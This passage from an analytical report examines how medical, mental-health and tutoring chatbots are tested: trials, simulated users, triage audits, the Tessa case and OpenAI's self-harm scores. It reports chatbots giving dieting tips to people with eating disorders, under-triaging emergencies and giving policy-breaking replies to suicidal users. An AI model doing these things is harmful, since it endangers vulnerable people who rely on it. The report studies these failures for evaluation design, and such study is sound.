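The two sides partly agree about the first approval. Jacobson has run a randomized trial himself, and his concern about patients with several disorders fits the committee's wish for few exclusions. It is harder to decide what to require after an update. Requiring a new twelve-week trial for every new model would leave patients with outdated software or persuade developers to avoid the FDA altogether. But letting developers decide when a change matters is risky, because they have the most to gain from a quick release.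 A compromise would be to repeat the safety tests for every update and the full trial only when the underlying model or the style of therapy changes. Areán similarly said that any new therapeutic strategy to emerge from a model should get its own trial.

Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended offering apps as wellness products, a route that avoids most of these demands. His company's wellness app, Ash, offers support with stress and relationships. Hull argued that unmet need is driving people towards generative AI anyway, that well-designed products can help them at low risk, and that the FDA's existing rules cover the main dangers. When Torous asked how users would know the difference between wellness and medical care, Hull replied that users are told repeatedly, before and during use, that Ash cannot diagnose and that they should combine it with professional care.

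Zuckerman objected, persuasively, that people don't stay in the wellness category, because someone who downloads an app for stress can be in a crisis a month later. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed advice to seek it. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that users often ignore frequent alerts, and the committee member Tom Maddox said that reminders alone cannot stop people from trusting a machine too much. Hull may be right that most users of Ash face little risk, but showing this would require data on what happens to the users who deteriorate.

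Caution also has a downside. Valley News (2026) reported that in August 2026 people could still use Therabot only in approved studies, and that Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market. People could already download apps that call themselves AI therapists.

The committee's demands would also not apply to the chatbots most people use. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it would cover only devices intended for mental health conditions, not generally available AI tools. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT reduced depression scores about as much as the purpose-built therapy chatbot did. But OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a treatment for depression, so ChatGPT would not have to meet any of the standards the committee discussed.

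## General assistants answering medical questions from the public

ChatGPT and similar assistants also answer questions about physical symptoms, and again no regulator requires them to achieve a set result first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) cites surveys in which one in six American adults used a chatbot for health information at least once a month. The paper's own trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, tested three models alone and with members of the public using them, and the two sets of results were very different.

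### The Oxford trial

The team, led from the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. In each, they chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

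The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but was better at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

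Part of the fall in named conditions may be due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But the same rule applied to the control group, so it is unlikely to explain why people did better without a model.

The trial's design would work well as an acceptance test, which an assistant would pass only if people chose the right response more often with it than with their usual methods. All three models would have failed, though they may still have helped or harmed a little, because with 600 answers per group the 95% interval for a difference extends almost 6 percentage points either way.

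### How correct answers got lost

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Relevant conditions appeared in about seven in ten conversations but in only about a third of users' final answers. Correct answers were therefore lost both when users described the symptoms and when they decided what to do with the reply.

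Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to that person, but recommended that the other lie down in a dark room.

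Users then had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number.

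Doctors deal with missing facts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. To test this skill in an assistant, a tester can give each volunteer one decisive fact, such as the sudden onset of a headache, and tell them to reveal it only if the assistant asks.

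Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The researchers treat their results as a lower bound but doubt that better medical knowledge in the models will automatically help users. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with human participants and newer models. The original took under eight weeks and participants received £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, so a developer could afford to run such a trial for every major update.

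### Exam questions and simulated users as substitutes

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did when using them. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the related exam questions, but fewer than 20% of its users answered the scenario correctly.

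The researchers then replaced the human participants with simulated users. A copy of GPT-4o received each scenario, played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted one of the three models. In these 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their choices were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right response or none did.

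The simulation gave only a weak indication of which scenarios people would find hard. People's accuracy was 20 to 33 percentage points higher, depending on the model, in scenarios where every simulated user chose the right response than in those where none did. Simulated users' accuracy in naming conditions had no relationship to people's. These estimates are rough because there were ten scenarios per model, and a better simulation might predict difficulty more accurately. The simulated users here worked from a clearly written case and were instructed not to invent anything, so they were unlikely to forget a symptom or describe it badly.

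*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which Amazon's health AI group released in July 2026, is a much more elaborate simulation. It tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios. Each simulated patient has a personality and a health record, and may have several illnesses and take several medicines. The agent can also act for the patient, for instance by booking an appointment or managing a prescription. A panel of language models grades each conversation on 102 criteria that clinicians helped to develop.

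The models differed most on triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The weakest passed in 32% of cases and the strongest in 88%. A typical failure, which an exam question could not detect, was to carry out an administrative request, such as booking a routine appointment, without asking about the symptoms behind it. On clinical safety and accurate use of the tools, the leading models failed in only 1% to 3% of cases. In some of these, they left out crisis resources in an emergency.

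The graders' scores agreed with clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, at least as often as clinicians agreed with each other. However, scores one point apart on the five-point scale also counted as agreement, so a grader and a clinician can agree by this measure and still reach opposite decisions if the pass mark lies between their scores.

Simulated patients are useful for finding faults and for comparing a new version with the old one. Before using them for a final decision, a developer would have to show that scores with simulated patients predict results with real ones. Clinicians reviewed the realism of the profiles and conversations in *PatientAgentBench*, but a conversation can look realistic to a clinician even if the simulated patient doesn't leave out information that real users would.

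### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, without human users, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

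In emergencies, 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 replies (51.6%) were not urgent enough (under-triage). In all 33, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In non-urgent cases, 83 of 128 replies (64.8%) were too urgent (over-triage), though none sent the patient to the emergency department. Over-triage was 95% when these cases described symptoms without test results or measurements, as most messages from the public would.

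The emergency figure is a limited guide to emergencies in general, because all 64 replies concerned either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 replies. Pooling the two sets would cut the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). A criterion for under-triage therefore has to fix the mix of emergencies in advance, preferably to match the emergencies users actually bring.

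The required answer format also affects the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same 60 cases through six other recent models. Under-triage of the emergencies was 17% with the original prompt, 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a letter.

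Every free-text "miss" advised care soon, but not an immediate trip to the emergency department. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient could not check them. The graders, which were language models, scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as under-triage. A doctor reviewed a sample of 23 replies and considered 20 safe.

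Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue convincingly that a single reply is a poor measure of triage, although they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In about 60% of the free-text replies, the advice depended on something the patient still had to check or report. They propose a test in which the model's follow-up questions receive scripted answers. That test would still not measure whether users act on good advice, which they often failed to do in the Oxford trial. A frightened patient may stay home after reading a reply with three conditions in it, even if a doctor would find the reply satisfactory.

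Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would get worse results because they describe their symptoms less clearly than written cases do. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it for this product. Newer models have done better on other written cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage in 8% of high-risk respiratory cases for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1, with 50 replies from each. These rates can't be compared directly with the 51.6% because the cases and models differ.

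### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, takes a patient's history by asking questions and then suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it in 2025 with 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the appointment, and their clinician received the transcript.

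A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen. The doctor had to stop the conversation if anyone was in immediate danger, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if its replies could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Nobody had to stop a conversation. Three times, the doctor spoke to the patient about the content: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation.

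Zero stops in 100 conversations rules out a true stop rate above about 3%, by the rule of three. That bound covers two models combined, because the researchers switched to a faster one after 50 conversations to reduce delays. The bound for the second model alone is about 6%. The protocol defined when to stop a conversation but not how many stops would mean AMIE had failed, so the result is reassuring but can't be judged against a pass mark.

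The clinic's staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, and none of the participants turned out to need it. The study therefore contains no evidence about under-triage of emergencies, the failure that matters most in the ChatGPT Health test. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful.

Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, the researchers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and at the top in 56%. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own diagnosis, so the final diagnoses used to judge AMIE were not fully independent of it. AMIE tended to be more accurate in the 52 cases where no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis.

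AMIE also wrote a treatment plan for each patient as a shadow deployment, meaning that the researchers recorded the plans but showed them to neither the patients nor the clinicians. Doctors who rated the plans without knowing their source found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine patients and read their records.

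### What each test environment can reveal

The environments below run from the most artificial to the most realistic.

| Environment | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Gaps in medical knowledge | Whether the assistant asks for facts that a user leaves out |
| Simulated users | Faults in long conversations, and changes after an update | What real people forget, misunderstand or ignore |
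| Paid volunteers with scenarios | Whether people decide better with the assistant than without it | How people describe pain they actually feel, or act when afraid |
| Shadow deployment | Whether the advice suits real cases, at no risk to patients | Whether patients would follow the advice |
| Supervised patients | How patients talk to the assistant, and how often staff must step in | What happens without staff, and failures too rare for a small trial |
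| Ordinary use | Who uses the assistant and what for, and rare harms if someone traces them | Often, whether the advice was right |

A serious failure in an artificial test is usually reason enough to hold a system back, but a good result only justifies moving to a more realistic test. Most research stops before that step. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that they mostly relied on public benchmarks, simulated settings, old data or small expert evaluations.

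Shadow deployment doesn't test whether a conversational agent can take a good history. If a nurse conducts the call and the chatbot only records what it would have advised, the chatbot is working from the nurse's questions, so the test can only show whether it draws the right conclusion from a good history. Brodeur and colleagues avoided this problem by letting AMIE conduct the conversation and hiding only the treatment plan, which meant that a doctor had to watch the conversation.

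Records of ordinary use cover the most cases but contain the least information about each one. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker, over 28 weeks in 2025. The logs include users' age, sex and symptoms, the recommended urgency and what users said they would do next, but no later diagnosis. If one session in 1,000 had ended in dangerous advice, that would be about 117 sessions, which could not be identified from the logs alone. A service could find such cases by checking the later medical records of a random sample of consenting users.

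### Who is missing from the tests

Tests often underrepresent the people most likely to struggle with an assistant. The Boston clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, an account on the clinic's website, English as their recorded primary language and a single main complaint. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. More than half of the clinic's urgent appointments were for people over 60, while about half of the participants were under 50.

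These exclusions are hard to apply in a public service. Two people in the study passed the screening and then told AMIE about a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, because their real concern differed from the one they had given when booking. The researchers removed them from the study, but a public assistant would have to reply to people like them.

Some groups were also very small. About eight participants in Boston were Hispanic, too few to say much about safety for that group. The Oxford study had a much larger sample, matched to the UK population, but everyone in it spoke English and could complete an online study, and nobody was ill at the time. A real patient may be in pain, or may have three long-term conditions and not know which one is causing a new symptom.

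In theory, simulated patients can fill some of these gaps. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests how well models explain care to patients leaving hospital, balances high and low health literacy across its 320 cases and varies the patients' personalities. In *DischargeSim* (2025), a similar benchmark, models' results changed with the simulated patient's literacy, education and emotional state, so a test with only confident, well-educated patients would have been misleading. However, *DischargeSim* uses mainly English-language cases and acknowledges that scripted patients may be more predictable than real ones.

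Tests in each language need their own emergency cases. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested a general-purpose model on symptoms described in Japanese and found that it persistently under-triaged cases with warning signs, even when its settings made its answers more consistent. Passing an English test gives a developer evidence about the assistant's performance only in English, even if the assistant is offered in 50 languages.

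People in acute distress are the hardest group to test, since no ethical trial would ask someone with crushing chest pain to type to a chatbot before getting help. Testers could at least learn from recorded emergency calls how such people speak, then have volunteers or simulated users write similarly short, confused messages. This obstacle doesn't apply to people with low literacy, people with several illnesses or speakers of other languages. A developer can set a minimum number of participants from each group, give each group its own threshold, and exclude untested groups from the intended use.

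## Chatbots and people in a suicidal crisis

In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Tessa was not a suicide prevention service, but crisis services can learn from the case because Tessa gave this advice even though it had earlier had good results in a randomized trial.

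### A tested chatbot that changed

In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used a version of the chatbot that could send only prewritten replies or joined a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell slightly more among the chatbot's users than among women on the waiting list, with a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations at both three and six months. The users' odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. The chatbot made no difference to depression or anxiety.

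The developers also read transcripts. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes six months of conversations with 2,409 users. Some early replies were badly wrong. When one user expressed self-hatred after Tessa asked what they liked about themselves, Tessa told them to keep recognizing those great qualities. The team rewrote such replies, then reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors. If those lines were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below about 1 in 8,800. The reviewers had no threshold or scoring guide, but they checked a fixed script thoroughly in no more than 60 hours.

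None of this evidence covered the version of Tessa that failed. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature that wrote new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

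Tessa's users had probably changed too. The development study screened out women who already seemed to have an eating disorder and referred them elsewhere, including to NEDA's helpline. In 2023 NEDA was closing that helpline and promoting Tessa to people struggling with eating disorders. One of them, Sharon Maxwell, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders and soon received dieting tips. The tips might have been harmless for most people, but a focus on losing weight can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

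There had been earlier warnings. In October 2022 the director of another eating disorders charity complained that Tessa was urging her to choose "healthy" snacks, and in early 2023 the generative feature produced an answer that broke NEDA's guidelines. Each time, someone dealt with the answer and the service continued. Tessa might have been taken offline months earlier if a rule set in advance had required suspending the service after any diet advice until it passed a new test. A rule treating generated replies as a new product would have required that test before the feature went live.

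### Hard conversations and ordinary ones

NEDA chose to offer a chatbot to people with a particular problem, but general assistants have users in crisis because so many people use them for other purposes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite an estimate of 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

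OpenAI also tested ChatGPT on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to an automated grader, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standard 77% of the time, and the updated October version met it 91% of the time.

ChatGPT's failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, perhaps much lower, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI describes such tests as closer to a "worst case", typically very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from older models. Taking 9% of 1.2 million people gives 108,000 a week, which is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people ChatGPT fails. A reply can also fall short of the company's standard without being dangerous.

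The scores also depend on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the same update raised the share of replies within policy from 87.4% to 93.3% on one set of self-harm conversations, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on a set about instructions for self-harm.

OpenAI estimates that the update reduced substandard replies in self-harm conversations by 65% in actual use, but it does not give the rate before or after. The fall could have been from 20% to 7% or from 0.2% to 0.07%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes an update that lets ChatGPT take account of earlier warning signs, also omits these rates. It reports that "safe-response performance" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

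### Newer scores and a missing pass mark

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) does give absolute scores for two self-harm tests. One uses difficult examples based on real conversations. In the other, a simulated user keeps up a long conversation and adapts to the model's replies. The table shows the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Difficult examples | Simulated users |
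|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |

OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke policy in 14.4% of its replies to simulated users, about six times as often as GPT-5.4. OpenAI released the model despite this result. The scores come without sample sizes, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. ChatGPT has safeguards outside the model that may stop some bad replies.

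A rate per reply also does not show how many conversations went wrong. If each simulated conversation had ten replies, a rate of 14.4% could mean that every reply was bad in about one conversation in seven, or that every conversation had at least one bad reply.

The card says OpenAI tests the bare model to ensure that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it gives no numerical threshold for self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, uses the same phrase. It reports significant gains for Astra in conversations where signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later that month, did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in the mental health and self-harm tests with simulated users. The card's biology tests, by contrast, do have numerical thresholds, such as a score of 54% on questions about laboratory protocols, which OpenAI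 uses as an indicator of "High" capability. The company does not appear to have published a comparable number for replies to people in crisis.

The current self-harm tests are poorly suited to a pass mark. OpenAI builds them around cases that its models get wrong and has introduced harder cases as scores approached the maximum, so a score of 95% may mean different things in different years. A developer could use the hard cases to find faults and base the release decision on a separate set of conversations, fixed in advance and kept out of training. That set should include both ordinary and hard cases, in known proportions.

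The July card also describes a test closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. OpenAI predicted that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental health policy, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

This figure is small, but most conversations have nothing to do with mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the main emergencies in its mental health category. The two figures use different definitions and come from imperfect graders, so dividing one by the other would be a mistake. Still, failures that are very rare among all replies may be common among replies to people at risk. A pass mark should therefore limit failures as a share of the conversations in which someone is at risk.

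### What clinicians agree on

OpenAI's standard for a good reply draws on the judgement of more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. They wrote ideal replies and rated the models' answers. They evaluated 630 answers about self-harm and suicide and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

However, the clinicians often disagreed. Across the mental health topics, they gave the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If they had judged half of all replies desirable, they would have agreed half the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. A difference of a few percentage points between two models may therefore depend on who graded the replies.

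One way around this is to take a majority vote, as the reading centre did for the retinal photographs in the IDx-DR trial. A developer could also separate matters of style from replies that almost every clinician would forbid, such as encouragement to attempt suicide. Matters of style could have a percentage threshold, while forbidden replies could have a limit of zero, like the reversed readings in the glucose rule. The zero limit would need a minimum number of test conversations, because a small test could miss forbidden replies by chance.

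The test messages matter as much as the grading. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which chatbots handled ambiguous signals and intermediate levels of risk poorly. In one example, GPT-4o treated a thinly veiled sign of suicidal thinking as a factual question and answered it. A test of only explicit statements would miss such failures. The test also needs harmless messages that sound alarming, such as "this deadline is killing me", because otherwise a chatbot could pass by treating everybody as suicidal.

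### Why most alarms are false

A service can also try to detect people at risk and respond to them differently, for instance by involving a human. Suppose a detector monitors a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both invented for this example.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
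| No alarm | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the alarms are true (1,350 of 11,335), because even a small error rate among a million healthy users produces more alarms than the few people at risk do. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99.86% for half of the alarms to be true. OpenAI makes the same point about rare conditions and accepts some false positives to find more unsafe conversations.

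The 0.15% figure also depends on imperfect detection. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and caught 90% of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.06%, and two thirds of the flagged users would not be at risk. But the figure counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who hint at their intentions or hide them. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

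A second check by human reviewers removes many false alarms. If they confirm 95% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones, 72% of the remaining alarms are true, although the number of people missed rises from 150 to about 218. But this check would need many staff at scale, as would reading every message in a large version of Therabot. With 800 million weekly users, this detector would raise about 9 million alarms a week, and reading them at two minutes each would take more than 7,500 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

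### When to raise the alarm

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alarm sets off. Let F be the harm done by a needless response, and M the harm that the same response would avert if the person really is at risk. If p is the probability that the person is at risk, responding does more good than harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

A service with several possible responses needs a separate threshold for each. Suppose showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does a thousandth as much harm as showing it to someone who does need it would prevent. The service should then show the number whenever p is above about 0.1%. If an unnecessary police visit does a quarter as much harm as a needed one would prevent, the service should call the police only when p is above 20%. With these invented values, an average alarm from the detector would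 justify showing the number but not calling the police.

F is easy to underestimate. A needless alert could reveal a teenager's private thoughts to an abusive parent, and an unexpected visit from police can be frightening or worse. Either can also make people more secretive. The people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI partly to avoid stigma or burdening others, and some of them might stop confiding in a chatbot that often contacted someone else. Some of the next 150 people the detector misses could be users who learned to hide their thoughts after a false alarm.

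ChatGPT already has an alert for teenagers that leads to a human response. OpenAI tells parents that it may notify them in rare cases when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. It may also share information with emergency responders. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these safeguards had failed. The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

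Such an alert can fail at several points. OpenAI has acknowledged that the classifier it uses to block harmful content sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. A reviewer may dismiss a true alarm, or a parent may never see the notice. If each of these steps works 90% of the time, the alert reaches the parent in 73% of cases. An acceptance test should follow the alert from the teenager's message to the parent's phone and include a time limit, since an alert that arrives the next morning may be too late.

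### What should count as success?

OpenAI trains its models to direct people in danger to professional help such as crisis helplines, and a tester can easily check whether a reply does so. Ajmani and colleagues cite evidence that 988, the US suicide and crisis line, reduces immediate risk for people who call. But they also cite evidence that referrals from search engines do little to get people to call, and that few people use a hotline number that appears without regard to their situation. A chatbot could therefore score 100% on this check while leading few people to call.

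Ajmani and colleagues propose a more demanding aim. They collected written testimonies from 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. They conclude that a responsible intervention "increases the preparedness of the user to take a positive action" while steering the person away from harmful ones. The positive action might be calling 988, telling a sister or keeping an appointment the next day. The experts considered connection with other people essential.

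Under this definition, a chatbot can fail even if no single reply breaks a rule. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Scoring replies one at a time does not show whether a person in her position becomes more likely to tell someone. A tester would have to examine whole conversations, and preferably what the person does afterwards.

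The proposal is a reasonable basis for an endpoint, but the evidence for it is limited. The respondents came through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America, so they had already found one source of help. They described their most memorable experience, but the people whom chatbots failed most badly may be unable or unwilling to describe theirs. The testimonies also do not show that being more ready to seek help leads to fewer suicide attempts.

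Readiness can at least be measured. A service could ask users at the start and end of a conversation how likely they are to contact someone that night, then ask the next day whether they did. The next-day question is better because it concerns behaviour, but many people won't answer it, and those who don't may be the worst off. If 600 of 1,000 users reply and 300 of them have contacted someone, the success rate is 50% among those who replied but could be anywhere from 30% to 70% among all users, so a cautious criterion would use 30%.

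### The human comparator

A crisis line is the natural comparison for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people, but "as good as a crisis line" can serve as a threshold only once someone has measured the line's performance. Answering speed and the number of callers who hang up are easy to record but reveal little about the conversation. A tester would also want to know how often counsellors ask directly about suicide, recognize immediate danger and help the caller plan the next few hours. As in a comparison with therapists, graders would have to judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved the chatbot.

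Many people in crisis would not have spoken to a counsellor anyway. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that half of the adults who need mental health care never receive treatment. They also note that people who seek help fear being judged, and that the people who answer are often overworked volunteers. A chatbot that is somewhat worse than a trained counsellor may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise tell nobody, but it could endanger someone who uses it instead of calling 988. A non-inferiority margin that suits the first person would be too generous for the second, so a test should record what each user would otherwise have done.

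### The limits of randomization

Randomly assigning people in crisis to a chatbot or a counsellor would be the most informative experiment, but it would be very hard to justify. Randomization is ethical only while experts are unsure which option is better, and few would doubt that someone in immediate danger should have a counsellor. A person in acute distress may also be unable to weigh the risks and give meaningful consent. The Tessa trial could use a waiting list because its participants were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one.

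Researchers can still randomize what people receive on top of the usual help. For example, every user could get a number that connects them immediately to a counsellor, and a randomly chosen half could also get a chatbot's help in deciding what to say when they call. Ajmani and colleagues describe a related approach on the social network Tumblr, where researchers offered people who searched for terms such as self-harm or suicide a brief online programme, which reduced self-hate.

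Even an ethical trial would struggle to show that a chatbot prevents suicide attempts. Suppose 2% of the participants would normally attempt suicide within three months, and the chatbot reduces this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

people in each group. A smaller trial could use contact with another person as its main endpoint and count attempts and dangerous replies separately, under a stopping rule. With 300 people at risk and no dangerous reply to any of them, it could rule out a rate above about 1% per person.

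## AI tutors in schools

A correct answer from an AI tutor can harm a pupil's learning if it comes too early, and grading the tutor's replies for accuracy will not reveal this harm. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot for help with an equation, gets a clear and correct solution, and copies it. The homework improves and the teacher sees fewer mistakes, but the pupil may be no closer to solving the next equation alone. A harmful medical reply, by contrast, usually contains something an expert would object to.

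### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues looked for this harm in a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

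The classes differed only in the practice period. One group had course books and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more careful instructions, including to give hints without giving away the answer. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution and common pupil mistakes.

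The table shows average scores out of 100. Each score in the chatbot rows is the first group's average plus the estimated effect, and the 95% intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the study's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help | Exam difference from books only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
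| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

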